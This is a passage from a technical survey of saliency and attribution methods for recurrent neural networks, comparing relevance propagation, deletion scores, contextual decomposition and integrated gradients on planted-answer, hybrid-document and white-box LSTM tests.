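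They also listed the words with the highest values for "very positive" over all 2,210 test sentences. With squared gradients, the top ten included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully". With relevance propagation, they included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", but also "wall". The second list is much more plausible, but partly because relevance propagation keeps the sign of an effect, which squaring discards. The comparison didn't include gradient times input, which also keeps the sign. A list that matches what readers expect of positive words is also weak evidence about what the network computed.

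The sign did help explain errors. The network rated a very negative review as very positive. The review recommended that readers take the film off their "must-see list", and the relevance map marked that phrase as strong evidence against the correct grade.

In networks that use only rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, the basic form of relevance propagation gives the same result as gradient times input. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) points out that some papers wrongly extend this to LSTMs, where the gates and the tanh break the equivalence. Relevance propagation also lacks implementation invariance, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). For example, in a product of two numbers between 0 and 1, either could count as the gate, and the gate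 rule assigns no relevance to the one the researcher labels the gate.

The rule also ignores the effect a word has through gates. Suppose that "but" closes a forget gate, which erases the first clause from the cell state, and adds nothing to the state itself. The rule gives "but" zero relevance, even though it may reverse the network's answer. Its gradient will probably be small too, because a gate near 0 barely changes when its input changes slightly. The relevance that Arras and colleagues found for "not" measures only what the word contributed to the values passing through the network, and "not" may have had an equally large effect by opening or closing gates.

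## Removing words and separating their contributions

The direct way to detect the effect of a word such as "but", which may act only by closing a gate, is to delete it, run the network again and measure how far the score moves:

importance of a word = score of the full sentence − score without the word

Unlike a gradient, this leave-one-out score captures the full effect of the saturated input in the tanh example. It requires one forward pass per word, plus one for the full sentence.

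Researchers can delete the word, set its embedding to zero or put another word in its place. The choice can affect the result. Deleting the word shortens the sentence by one step, while a zero embedding still takes up a step, during which the gates act on the memory.

### Omission scores

Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017), in *Representation of Linguistic Form and Function in Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how far a deletion moves the hidden state instead of the output:

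omission(i) = 1 − cosine(h_full, h_without_i)

Here h_full is the hidden state at the end of the sentence, and h_without_i is the hidden state at the end of the same sentence without word i. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If a deletion moves a two-unit state from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.96 and the omission score is 0.04. If the deletion instead halves both values, to (0.4, 0.3), the omission score is 0 because the direction hasn't changed.

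They applied the score to a model with two GRUs that share word embeddings and learned from the same image captions. The visual GRU reads a caption and then predicts a vector that describes the picture. The textual GRU predicts the next word. Any difference between their scores should therefore come mainly from their different tasks.

For the caption "a baby sits on a bed laughing with a laptop computer open", the visual GRU had high scores for "baby" and "bed" and a slightly raised one for "laptop". The textual GRU's scores were more even. Kádár and colleagues also retrieved the photograph closest to the visual GRU's prediction, which showed a baby on a bed with a laptop for the full caption and a man lying on a bed when "baby" was removed.

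The 2016 preprint of the paper breaks the scores down by word class and grammatical role. In the visual GRU, nouns had the highest scores, followed by adjectives and then verbs, while most function words scored low. The textual GRU was more sensitive than the visual one to prepositions, determiners and particles. The low scores for verbs are a little surprising in a network that has to predict an image of a scene, and the preprint suggests that this task is a poor way to learn what verbs mean.

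A noun's score also varied with its grammatical role. Nouns mattered a lot as subjects and little as the second item in a pair, like "baby" in "a cow and its baby eating grass". They usually mattered little as modifiers too, like "clock" in "clock tower". "Water" was an exception, probably because a water balloon looks nothing like other balloons. The software that labelled the grammar had often marked "zebra" as a modifier when it was the subject, which made it look like another exception.

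To check that the omission scores reflected more than vocabulary, the researchers predicted them from the words alone. On held-out captions, the words explained 48% of the variation in scores for the visual GRU and 38% for the textual one. Adding each word's role and position improved the predictions more for the visual GRU than for a baseline that sums word embeddings and so cannot respond to word order.

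The comparison is less fair to the textual GRU. The omission scores are computed at the end of the caption, when the textual GRU has no more words to predict, so they show which words still affect its final state rather than which words influenced its earlier predictions. The scores also ignore the length of the state vector. This is harmless for the visual GRU, because its training depends only on the direction of the predicted vector. In the textual GRU, halving the state would make the predicted probabilities more even, but the omission score would not change.

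### Erasing words and dimensions

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, measured the effect of a deletion on the loss. Two of the three had worked on the 2015 sensitivity maps, and the new paper criticises that method for assuming that the score is a linear combination of the inputs. Their measure is:

importance = (loss without the word − loss with it) / loss with it

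(The printed formula has the opposite sign, but this version matches the tables.)

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky tested a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. "Masterpiece" had an importance of 3.3 in the plain network, 32 in the LSTM and 104 in the bidirectional LSTM. They again attribute the difference to the gates.

Because the formula divides by the original loss, some of the difference may only reflect confidence, as with the colours of a loss map. If deleting a word lowers the probability of the right answer from 90% to 50%, its importance is 5.6. If the probability falls from 99% to 50%, the importance is 68, although the two falls are nearly the same size.

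Negative scores helped find errors. They mark words whose removal makes the network more likely to give the right answer, such as "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" and "skip" in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity".

The team also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the network's answer. Their hotel reviews averaged 120 words, and a review of that length has about 10³⁶ possible combinations of words to remove. That is too many to test, so they trained a second network to choose the words, rewarding it more for changing the answer with fewer deletions. This method finds groups of words that matter together, but it may not find the smallest set.

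Erasing single dimensions of the word embeddings revealed redundancy. In classifiers that used GloVe, a standard set of embeddings, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When the researchers removed it and retrained, dimension 26 became dominant. When they removed both and retrained, importance spread over many dimensions and performance didn't drop. Both dimensions were correlated with how common a word is.

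Redundant words can mask each other's effects in the same way. Suppose a review calls a film "awful" and "dreadful", and the score for "negative" is tanh(2n), where n is the number of harsh words. The score is 0.999 with both words, 0.964 with either one and 0 with neither. Leave-one-out gives each word 0.035, so a map would leave both almost uncoloured, even though the score depends entirely on the pair.

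### How far back words and their order matter

Deletion can also measure how far back a network's memory goes. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) changed the preceding text given to a trained LSTM language model and measured how much worse it predicted the next word, using the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 60 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words. Their model had three layers, with hidden states of 1,150 units.

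They used the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. These are the distances beyond which each change made little or no difference:

| Change to the earlier text | Distance from the predicted word |
|---|---|
| Cut it off completely | 150 tokens (Penn Treebank), 250 (WikiText-2) |
| Shuffle or reverse all of it | 50 tokens |
| Shuffle or reverse one stretch of 20 tokens | 20 tokens |
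| Drop the function words | about 20 tokens |

The model was still sensitive to which words had occurred between 50 and roughly 200 tokens back, but not to their order. To check that it wasn't ignoring this stretch, Khandelwal and colleagues replaced it with random text from the training set, which hurt the model's predictions more than shuffling did. They describe the model's memory of distant words as a rough sense of the topic.

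The model could copy a word that had occurred recently, but it mostly relied on the topic to predict one that had last occurred far back. For words that had last occurred more than 50 tokens back, removing that occurrence raised perplexity by 2%, while removing all the distant text raised it by 12%. For words that had occurred nearby, removing the occurrence raised perplexity by almost 9%, and removing the distant text raised it by about 3.5%.

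The model also used context from further back than its training gradients went, which was about 70 tokens. Changing that limit, the size of the model or the dropout rate hardly changed how far back it used context. The quote cell that Karpathy and colleagues mapped also worked over spans longer than its training cut-off, so this ability seems to be general rather than specific to one cell.

A heat map of one sentence couldn't have shown most of this. Sentences in these collections average 21 to 24 tokens, so such a map ends well before the distances at which word order stops mattering. A map with one colour per word also can't show an effect of order, because that effect depends on how the words are arranged rather than on any single word.

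But averages over a corpus can hide rare dependencies that a single map can show. The limits of 150 and 250 tokens are the points where perplexity was within 1% of its normal value. Suppose that one word in 500 depends on something further back, and that removing this context divides the word's probability by 150. The average loss then rises by only 0.01, which raises perplexity by about 1%. A closing bracket's dependence on a distant opening one could easily go unnoticed in such an average.

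The model had never seen cut or shuffled text in training, so some of the damage comes from the unfamiliar input. Khandelwal and colleagues therefore call the losses they measured upper bounds. Their model's perplexity rose by 25% when it was given only 13 tokens of context. They cite another LSTM, trained with 13 tokens of context, that came within about 8% of one with unlimited context. The two models differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that the mismatch between training and test input can have a large effect.

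A large effect also doesn't mean that the deleted text was useful. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) studied state-space models and a related recurrent design on texts four times as long as those in training. They removed everything before a given point and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1. In the models that performed poorly on long texts, removing the first few words changed predictions thousands of tokens later by a lot, even though in ordinary text those words should hardly affect such distant predictions.

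Buitrago Ruiz and Gu suggest that these models had adapted too closely to memory states from early in a text, because every training text was short and began with an empty memory. After brief further training in which each text started from the final memory state of another, the models handled long texts much better and the early tokens no longer had excessive influence. A measure based on changes in the output would have marked those tokens as important, even though their influence was part of the problem.

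### Why "not good" needs three numbers

Even a perfect deletion score for each word can't describe how two words act together. Suppose a network gives these scores for "positive":

| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| neither word | 0 |
| "good" | 2 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "not good" | −1.5 |

Removing "not" from the phrase raises the score by 3.5, so the leave-one-out importance of "not" is −3.5. Removing "good" raises the score by 1, so "good" gets −1 and looks like a negative word. The two values add up to −4.5, three times the score of the phrase.

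The joint effect is what remains after subtracting what each word does alone: −1.5 − 2 + 0.5 = −3. Leave-one-out counts it twice, once for each word. Another method averages each word's contribution over the two orders in which the words could be added. "Good" adds 2 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, for an average of 0.5, while "not" averages −2. These averages add up to −1.5 because each includes half of the joint effect. A reader who sees only 0.5 and −2 can't tell that "good" is strongly positive by itself, or that "not" has its effect mainly by reversing "good".

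### Splitting the LSTM's state

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, had already divided an LSTM's output among individual words without deleting any. For each word, they weighted the change in tanh(c) by the final output gate and the output weights, then took the exponential. The product of these factors is the score of a class before it is converted to a probability.

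The simple version credits a word with everything it added to the cell, even if a later forget gate erased it. A second version corrects for this by multiplying each contribution by the later forget gates. To test both, Murdoch and Szlam collected phrases with consistently large factors and built a classifier that only searches reviews for those phrases. On Yelp, the classifier was 86.5% accurate with the corrected factors and 81.2% with the simple ones, compared with 65.0% for phrases chosen by gradients and 95.3% for the LSTM itself. The phrases captured much of what the LSTM had learned, but both versions still give each word a single score.

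Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) introduced in *Beyond Word Importance*, works with phrases of any length. The researcher chooses a phrase and splits both of the LSTM's vectors at every step:

c = β_c + γ_c

h = β + γ

The β parts come from the phrase alone, and the γ parts contain everything else, including interactions between the phrase and other words. After the last word, the output weights turn β into a score for the phrase.

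Every gate applies a sigmoid to a sum, so its value doesn't divide neatly between the phrase and the rest. Murdoch and colleagues divide it by averaging each term's contribution over the orders in which the terms can be added, as in the "not good" example. In tanh(1 + 2), which is 0.995, the 1 adds 0.762 if it comes first and 0.031 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.396. The 2 gets the other 0.599.

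Once each gate is a sum of shares, the product f × c_prev multiplies out into separate terms. A term goes to β if it involves only the phrase, or the phrase and a gate's constant term. Otherwise it goes to γ.

Suppose that the first clause of a review has stored a value of 1 in a cell. At "but", the constant term would keep the forget gate at 0.9, but the word contributes −0.9, so the gate shuts and the cell returns to 0. The result depends on the phrase that the researcher chooses:

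| Chosen phrase | β_c | γ_c |
|---|---|---|
| First clause | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| "but" | 0 | 0 |
| First clause and "but" | 0 | 0 |

The joint effect is the value of β_c for the longer phrase minus the values for its two parts, or 0 − 0.9 − 0 = −0.9. This negative value is the erasure that relevance propagation missed. A map of single words would miss it here too, since "but" alone still gets 0.

Other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative in a Yelp review containing the phrase "used to be my favorite". Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Murdoch and colleagues then searched the treebank for reviews containing a long phrase whose sentiment is the opposite of the whole review's. Their method separated the scores of positive and negative phrases by 0.74, where 1 is complete separation, and the next best method separated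 them by 0.61. Its scores for the joint effects of words also distinguished phrases such as "isn't a bad film" from ones such as "isn't very interesting", while the corresponding leave-one-out scores for the two groups overlapped around zero.

They treat a negative score for "favorite" as a failure of the older methods, which isn't always fair. In the "not good" example, the leave-one-out value of −1 for "good" is correct, because removing the word makes the score less negative. Contextual decomposition instead measures what the phrase would contribute without its surroundings. It gives the first clause above a score of 0.9, although nothing of that clause remains in the cell.

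β and γ always add up to the full state, but the split between them is also approximate because averaging over orders is one of several ways to divide a gate. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) identifies the division of credit between a phrase and its interactions as a source of error.

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, extended the method to separate the sentence's contribution to a prediction from that of the model's own biases. They found that an LSTM relied strongly on a default when assigning number and gender. This fits the behavior of the Italian networks, which defaulted to the singular when Lakretz and colleagues removed their number units. For state-space models, *LaTIM* (2025) rewrites the computation of Mamba and Mamba-2 so that researchers can trace contributions from one token to another.

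### Deleting down to nonsense

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) removed the least important word from an input, recalculated the importance of the others and repeated this for as long as the prediction stayed the same. To save time, they scored importance with gradient times input, which selected the same words for removal as leave-one-out did. If the scores identify what a prediction depends on, the remaining words should be the ones a person would need.

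Often they weren't. One network answered questions about a paragraph on Nikola Tesla. Feng and colleagues reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the network still gave the right answer, with its confidence up from 0.78 to 0.91. They ran the procedure on three tasks, keeping several candidate deletions at each step to find the shortest inputs:

| Task | Average words left | Human score, original | Human score, reduced |
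|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 2.27 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Questions about an image | 2.30 | 76.1 | 40.6 |

The third task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An average of 1.50 words remained on this task. Confidence rose on the image questions and fell slightly on the other two tasks.

The fragments seem less absurd given that the researchers shortened only the question and kept the whole paragraph or image. "Flower?" still produced "yellow" because the image still showed a yellow flower. Results like this partly show that the network could predict the answer from the rest of the input.

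The results are stronger evidence against reading a map as a list of what each word contributes to a prediction. In one question, deleting a single unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. A leave-one-out score is valid only for the sentence it comes from, because deleting a word changes the interactions among the remaining words, and the old colours may no longer apply.

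Feng and colleagues blame much of this on overconfidence, since ordinary training never teaches a network to make less confident predictions on fragments. When they trained the networks further to do so on reduced inputs, the average reduced question about a paragraph grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words, while accuracy on normal questions barely changed. Some of the nonsense therefore came from how the networks had been trained rather than from deletion itself, though the reduced questions were still short after the further training.

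## Testing sensitivity maps against planted answers and human readers

What a person would need to answer a question is a poor guide to what a network uses. When Feng and colleagues cut a question about Tesla down to "did", the result looked absurd because no person could have answered it. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, describe a case from a collection of posts to 20 internet newsgroups. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times there, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a classifier probably learns to treat the name as a sign of electronics. Relevance propagation coloured the name in one such post, but the person who had marked the relevant words by hand left it out.

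If the classifier used the name, the map was faithful, because it reflected what the network computed. It was not very plausible, because it didn't match human intuition about how to recognise a post on electronics. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) takes this distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). A plausible but unfaithful map is harder to notice because it gives readers no reason to doubt it.

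Testing faithfulness requires knowing which words the network used. Nobody knows this for ordinary text, so researchers build data in which only certain planted inputs reveal the label. They train a network on this data and check whether the strongest colours fall on those inputs. The network also has to predict the label accurately. If its predictions are no better than chance, it hasn't used the planted inputs, and a map that leaves them uncoloured may be faithful.

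### Vanishing saliency

In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) planted the answer in random noise. Each example had 100 steps with 100 numbers per step. In one block, they added 1 to certain numbers for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The block came early (steps 0 to 30), in the middle (30 to 70) or late (70 to 100).

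They scored each map by its overlap with the input. At every point they took the smaller and the larger of two values, the strength of the map and the absolute size of the input, then divided the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. A score of 0 means no overlap. The table gives each network's accuracy, followed by the overlap score of its gradient map:

| Network | Early block | Middle block | Late block |
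|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.019 |
| LSTM with max pooling | 99.9%, 0.002 | 100%, 0.001 | 100%, 0.002 |
| LSTM with self-attention | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.045 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100%, 0.103 | 100%, 0.124 | 100%, 0.110 |

Max pooling gives the classifier the highest value each hidden unit reached at any step. Self-attention gives it weighted combinations of the hidden states from all steps.

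The early block is weak evidence about the plain LSTM's map, since the network's accuracy there was close to chance. The middle block is a better test because the LSTM classified almost every example correctly. Its map still coloured only the last few steps, which contained just noise. Ismail and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking product of forget gates derived earlier.

The scores depend on both the position and the strength of the colours. A map with the right pattern at a tenth of the strength would get about a tenth of the overlap. The pooled network scored near zero even on the late block, where distance can't be the reason, so its maps may have been faint. The formula also counts the noise as part of the input, so even a map of exactly the right block would score well below 1.

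Ismail and colleagues' other measure adds up the differences between the map and a correct answer of ones and zeros, then divides by the number of ones. A blank map scores exactly 1. On the middle block the LSTM scored 1.003, slightly worse than blank, and the best network scored 0.891. Even the successful maps, which had colour in the right place, were far from the planted answer by this measure.

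The best network used input-cell attention, which Ismail and colleagues proposed as a remedy. At each step, an ordinary LSTM receives only the current input, while their version receives learned weighted averages of all the inputs so far. This connects the last step directly to the first input, so the gradient no longer has to pass through every forget gate in between. When they applied the mechanism to only the last ten steps, the colours reached further back but still faded out.

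Input-cell attention helps someone who is about to train a network and wants readable maps, but not someone with an existing LSTM, because the new maps describe a different network. It can also reduce accuracy. When the block's position varied between examples, the network with input-cell attention classified 77.6% of them correctly, compared with 100% for the one with self-attention.

The experiment on brain scans is more persuasive than the synthetic one. Ismail and colleagues trained networks to identify a person's task from a recording of brain activity. In some recordings, a period of rest followed the task. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so that period held no useful information. Yet more than 70% of the features that the LSTM's map ranked in the top tenth came from the rest period.

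They then removed the top tenth of features and measured the loss of accuracy. The LSTM lost only 2% when the features came from its own map, but 6% when they came from the map of the input-cell network. So the LSTM did depend on earlier activity, and the map made from its own gradients did not show much of it.

### Hybrid documents and the subject of a verb

In text, unlike in brain scans or blocks of noise, useful words are scattered and often redundant. Poerner and colleagues took real sentences from their test documents, shuffled them, joined them in groups of ten and had a network classify each hybrid document. If the network labels a hybrid "electronics", the method scores a hit when the most strongly coloured word comes from a post about electronics.

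In their other test, a network reads a sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. When the prediction is right, the strongest colour should fall on the subject.

They applied these tests to LSTMs, GRUs and two faster relatives of them called quasi-recurrent networks. A convolutional network also took part in the hybrid test. The table shows the hit rates for the LSTMs, in per cent:

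| Method | Yelp hybrids | Newsgroup hybrids | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the gradient | 67 | 25 | 63 |
| Gradient times input | 81 | 59 | 73 |
| Integrated gradients | 85 | 60 | 78 |
| Deleting one word | 85 | 54 | 79 |
| Deleting seven words at a time | 91 | 77 | 66 |
| Setting one word to zero | 74 | 60 | 86 |
| Cell decomposition | 92 | 77 | 86 |
| Relevance propagation | 91 | 79 | 86 |
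| LIMSSE | 93 | 83 | 67 |
| Random word | 70 | 22 | 27 |

The norm of the gradient did about as well as chance on both kinds of hybrid. On the grammar test it did worse than a rule that always picks the word just before the verb, which scored 66. Poerner and colleagues attribute this to the missing sign, since a word that counts strongly against "electronics" gets as much colour as a word that counts for it. That can't be the whole reason, because the same measure scored 79 on newsgroup hybrids with the convolutional network, where a random word scored 21. Recurrence, or the gates that come with it, seems to make the measure perform worse.

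LIMSSE, their own method, is a variant of LIME. It takes 3,000 random stretches of one to six words from the text, runs the network on each, and fits word weights that best predict the results. This worked very well on hybrids, where a short phrase is often enough to identify the topic. On the grammar test it was no better than picking the word before the verb. If the subject is ten words away, no stretch contains both the subject and the place where the verb belongs, so the method tends to colour any noun with the right grammatical number.

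Deleting seven words at a time has the same trade-off. It helps when several words carry the same information. On the newsgroup hybrids, it raised the hit rate from 54 to 77. On the grammar test, the hit rate fell from 79 to 66, probably because deleting that many words destroys the structure of the sentence.

Cell decomposition, Murdoch and Szlam's method for dividing an LSTM's output among words, matched relevance propagation on the LSTM. Poerner and colleagues still advise against it because it follows only what the cell state carries forward by addition and ignores the other routes through the network. They recommend relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, which were the most consistent across tasks and networks. DeepLIFT resembles relevance propagation and compares each unit's value with its value on a baseline input.

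All the methods did worse when the network chose the wrong grammatical number. In those cases, the strongest colour should fall on a noun with the number the network predicted, since that noun may have misled it. Relevance propagation highlighted such a noun in 52% of cases, compared with 91% when the prediction was right. The target was also harder to hit, as a randomly chosen word would be correct only 12% of the time, down from 33%. Still, a map used to explain a network's mistake is probably less reliable than the examples of correct predictions suggest.

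The planted answers in these tests are approximate. A positive review can contain a complaint, and in "few if any events in history are", the word "few" is a good clue to the plural even though it isn't the subject. Poerner and colleagues accept that the absolute figures are unreliable but defend the comparisons between methods. Such comparisons are reasonable when the gap is as large as 25 versus 79, but less so when it is two or three points.

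### Planted shortcuts

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) made the planted answer much more certain. They were concerned that sentiment classifiers trained on movie reviews can learn to ignore most of a review if it contains a phrase such as "3 out of 10". A developer would want a map to reveal this.

The researchers copied a sample of the texts in each dataset, inserted tokens that occur nowhere in the original data at random positions, and added the altered copies to the dataset, making it 20% larger. In the simplest version, one token decides the label. In another, that token decides the label only if a context token is also present. In a third, two tokens appear together and their order decides the label, so "#0 … #1" means negative and "#1 … #0" means positive. For the two-token rules, they also scattered single tokens through ordinary texts without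 changing the labels, so that one token alone did not indicate the label.

They then checked that the networks used the rule. On texts that all contained the shortcut, every trained network was at least 99.7% accurate. Networks of the same design trained on the original data were 50% accurate on the same texts, so the remaining words didn't help predict the label and the shortcut must explain the higher accuracy. Performance on ordinary texts hardly changed.

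Their main score is precision. If the rule uses two tokens, precision is the share of the two most strongly coloured words that belong to it. The table gives the results on IMDB reviews, in per cent, for a bidirectional LSTM and for BERT:

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, with context | LSTM, order | BERT, one token | BERT, with context | BERT, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the gradient | 100 | 50 | 52 | 99 | 87 | 96 |
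| Gradient times input | 100 | 35 | 81 | 59 | 35 | 50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 99 | 67 | 80 | 59 | 35 | 50 |
| LIME | 100 | 66 | 80 | 99 | 77 | 71 |

All four methods found a single token in the LSTM almost every time, so that test barely distinguishes them. With two tokens, the gradient norm's score fell to about 50%, which usually means that one token ranked at the top and the other further down. On Wikipedia comments with the context rule, a reader would have had to check an average of 26 words, starting from the strongest colour, to find both.

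With BERT, the norm of the gradient was the best method by a wide margin. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, give the gradient a cleaner path back to the words, but they didn't test this. They ran each experiment only once, so a difference of a few points could be chance, though a fall from 87 to 50 is unlikely to be.

Seemingly minor implementation choices had large effects. Averaging a word's signed gradients instead of taking their norm cut BERT's precision on single tokens from 99% to 41%, because positive and negative gradients cancel. Changing the baseline of integrated gradients from zero to BERT's mask token raised precision on single tokens from 59% to 99%, while using 1,000 points along the path instead of 100 barely helped. Two papers' results for "gradients" or "integrated gradients" can therefore disagree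 because the papers tested different versions of the method.

A planted token is also unusually easy to find, because it is a new symbol and predicts the label perfectly under its rule. A real shortcut, such as a reviewer's rating, competes with other evidence. A method that misses planted tokens can hardly be trusted to find real shortcuts, but finding planted tokens is only a minimum standard.

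### Large language models and the consistency of maps

The LSTMs in these tests were small classifiers. Ding and Koehn studied language models, including a three-layer LSTM with 162 million parameters and a 16-layer transformer. A language model's prediction of "vote" after "At the polling station people" depends on both grammar and topic, so a map of that prediction mixes the two. To separate them, Ding and Koehn replaced the output layer with a small classifier for one property, such as whether the next verb is plural, and computed the gradients from that classifier.

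A map passed their test if the strongest noun that agreed with the prediction had a higher score than the strongest noun that didn't. A random map passes about half the time. These are the pass rates for verbs in newspaper sentences and for "he" or "she" in documents of up to several hundred words, in per cent:

| Method | LSTM, verbs | LSTM, pronouns | Transformer, verbs | Transformer, pronouns |
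|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 45.2 | 28.8 | 55.1 | 67.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 79.9 | 84.2 | 95.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 81.6 | 58.5 | 73.4 | 82.9 |

Gradient times input did worse than chance on the LSTM, although it had found the subject in 73% of cases in Poerner and colleagues' stricter test. Their LSTM had 50 units and was trained only to predict whether a verb was singular or plural. A method's score on a small network is evidently a poor guide to its score on a large one, even when both are LSTMs and the tasks are nearly the same.

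The LSTM and the transformer predicted pronoun gender about equally well, so weaker prediction probably doesn't explain why the LSTM's maps were worse on long documents. Ding and Koehn suspect that gradients shrink over the many recurrent steps, which would match the findings of Ismail and colleagues.

They classify this as a test of plausibility, because the expected answer comes from grammar rather than from the network. In one sentence, a smaller transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, but all three methods pointed to a singular noun that wasn't the subject. The maps may have been wrong, or the network may have used the wrong noun to predict the right verb form. The short-range number units that Lakretz and colleagues found would allow this whenever the nearest noun happens to agree with the verb.

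Ding and Koehn tested faithfulness by measuring how consistent the maps were. They replaced nouns with others of the same kind, turning "The nun bought the son a gift because" into "The woman bought the boy a gift because", and computed the correlation between the maps for the two versions. They also trained a smaller network to imitate the original and compared the two networks' maps on the same text.

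On artificial sentences about verb agreement, SmoothGrad's maps for the LSTM matched the grammar best, with a pass rate of 95.0% against 88.8% for integrated gradients. But they were less stable when the nouns changed, with a correlation of about 0.48 against 0.74 for integrated gradients. No method's maps for the LSTM and its imitator, which had only one layer fewer, had a correlation above 0.55 on any of the four datasets.

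Consistency is only indirect evidence of faithfulness. A map that always coloured the second word of a sentence would correlate perfectly in both tests but contain no information about the network. Low correlation is ambiguous too, because the imitator may reach the same answers in another way, in which case faithful maps of the two networks should differ.

A test by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), which Hao (2020) describes in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, checks whether a map depends on what the network learned. The researcher replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compares the maps. If the map looks much the same after all the trained weights are gone, its colours came from the input or the architecture. Hao cites this work as evidence that some attribution methods are insensitive to the model's behaviour. Passing the test is only weak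 evidence that a map is meaningful, because a pattern computed from the weights in some meaningless way would also change when the weights do.

### Why the rankings change

The simplest test with an exact answer is arithmetic. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* describes LSTMs with a single unit that learned to add two numbers placed among others in a sequence. Each of the two should receive relevance equal to its value, and the rest should receive none. Gradient times input, setting inputs to zero, relevance propagation with the gate rule and contextual decomposition all did this almost perfectly. The plain gradient did badly because the gradient of a sum is 1 for each number, whatever its size. Fewer methods succeeded on subtraction, though gradient times input still did.

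Hao removed the remaining uncertainty by setting the weights by hand. One task was to decide whether a string contains certain pairs of letters in order, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. Two LSTMs solved it perfectly in different ways. The first, a counting network, tallied the letters and the completed pairs. The other simulated a finite automaton, replacing the contents of its memory with its new state at every step.

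To compare the maps, Hao deleted the most strongly coloured letter, recomputed the map and repeated this until no pair was left. A good map achieves this with few deletions. The table shows the average share of the string deleted, in per cent:

| Method | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Setting a letter to zero | 61.8 | 52.6 |
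| Relevance propagation | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Sum of gradients | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |

Integrated gradients went from nearly optimal to nearly random when the mechanism changed but the task, strings and answers stayed the same. This probably best explains why rankings differ between studies. Each method suits only some mechanisms, and nobody knows in advance which mechanism a trained network has.

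In the automaton network, relevance propagation and gradient times input coloured only the last letter. Setting a letter to zero failed differently. The zero input happened to return this network to its starting state, which erased the effect of every earlier letter. In "aacb", which contains the pair a–b, setting "c" to zero leaves the network with only "b", and its answer changes from yes to no. The map therefore colours "c", even though "c" is not part of the pair.

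Integrated gradients can give the two networks different attributions even though it satisfies implementation invariance, the property that equal functions get equal attributions. The networks agree on every real string, but the method also runs them on inputs partway between zero and a letter, where they can behave differently.

Hao also found a case in which a network's maps got worse as its accuracy improved. A one-unit LSTM compared the number of a's and b's in a string. As Hao pushed its gates closer to their limits, its accuracy rose from 90.1% to 100%, but the share of strings in which relevance propagation left a balanced opening stretch (one with equal numbers of a's and b's) completely blank rose from 0.2% to 99.8%. The count is zero after such a stretch, so relevance propagation has nothing to divide among the letters. Trained LSTMs rarely have gates so close to their limits, but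 these extreme cases make the causes of failure easy to see.

Rankings also depend on what a test measures. Consider two networks with a single input x, one computing f = x and the other g = 3x − 2x². Both output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. At x = 1, integrated gradients with a zero baseline assign x the value 1 in both networks, because the attribution must equal the total change in output. Both maps are correct if the test removes x. If the test instead raises x slightly, f rises and g falls, which the plain gradient shows but the identical maps do not. A single number per word cannot give both the effect of removing the word and the effect of changing its input slightly.

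The finding that has held up best across these studies is that the norm of the gradient is a poor guide to which words an LSTM relies on when more than one matters. There is good support for recommending relevance propagation for LSTMs, but Bastings and colleagues and Ding and Koehn left it out of their comparisons. None of these studies included a state-space model such as Mamba. Ding and Koehn advise testing a method on the exact model in question, and planted shortcuts are a practical way to do that with newer recurrent designs.

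### People as judges and as readers

Poerner and colleagues also tested their methods against human judgment, using newsgroup posts about medicine and electronics for which a person had listed the relevant words. For the LSTM, the word that relevance propagation coloured most strongly was on the list in 74% of posts, compared with 14% for gradient times input, 7% for the norm of the gradient and 6% for a word chosen at random.

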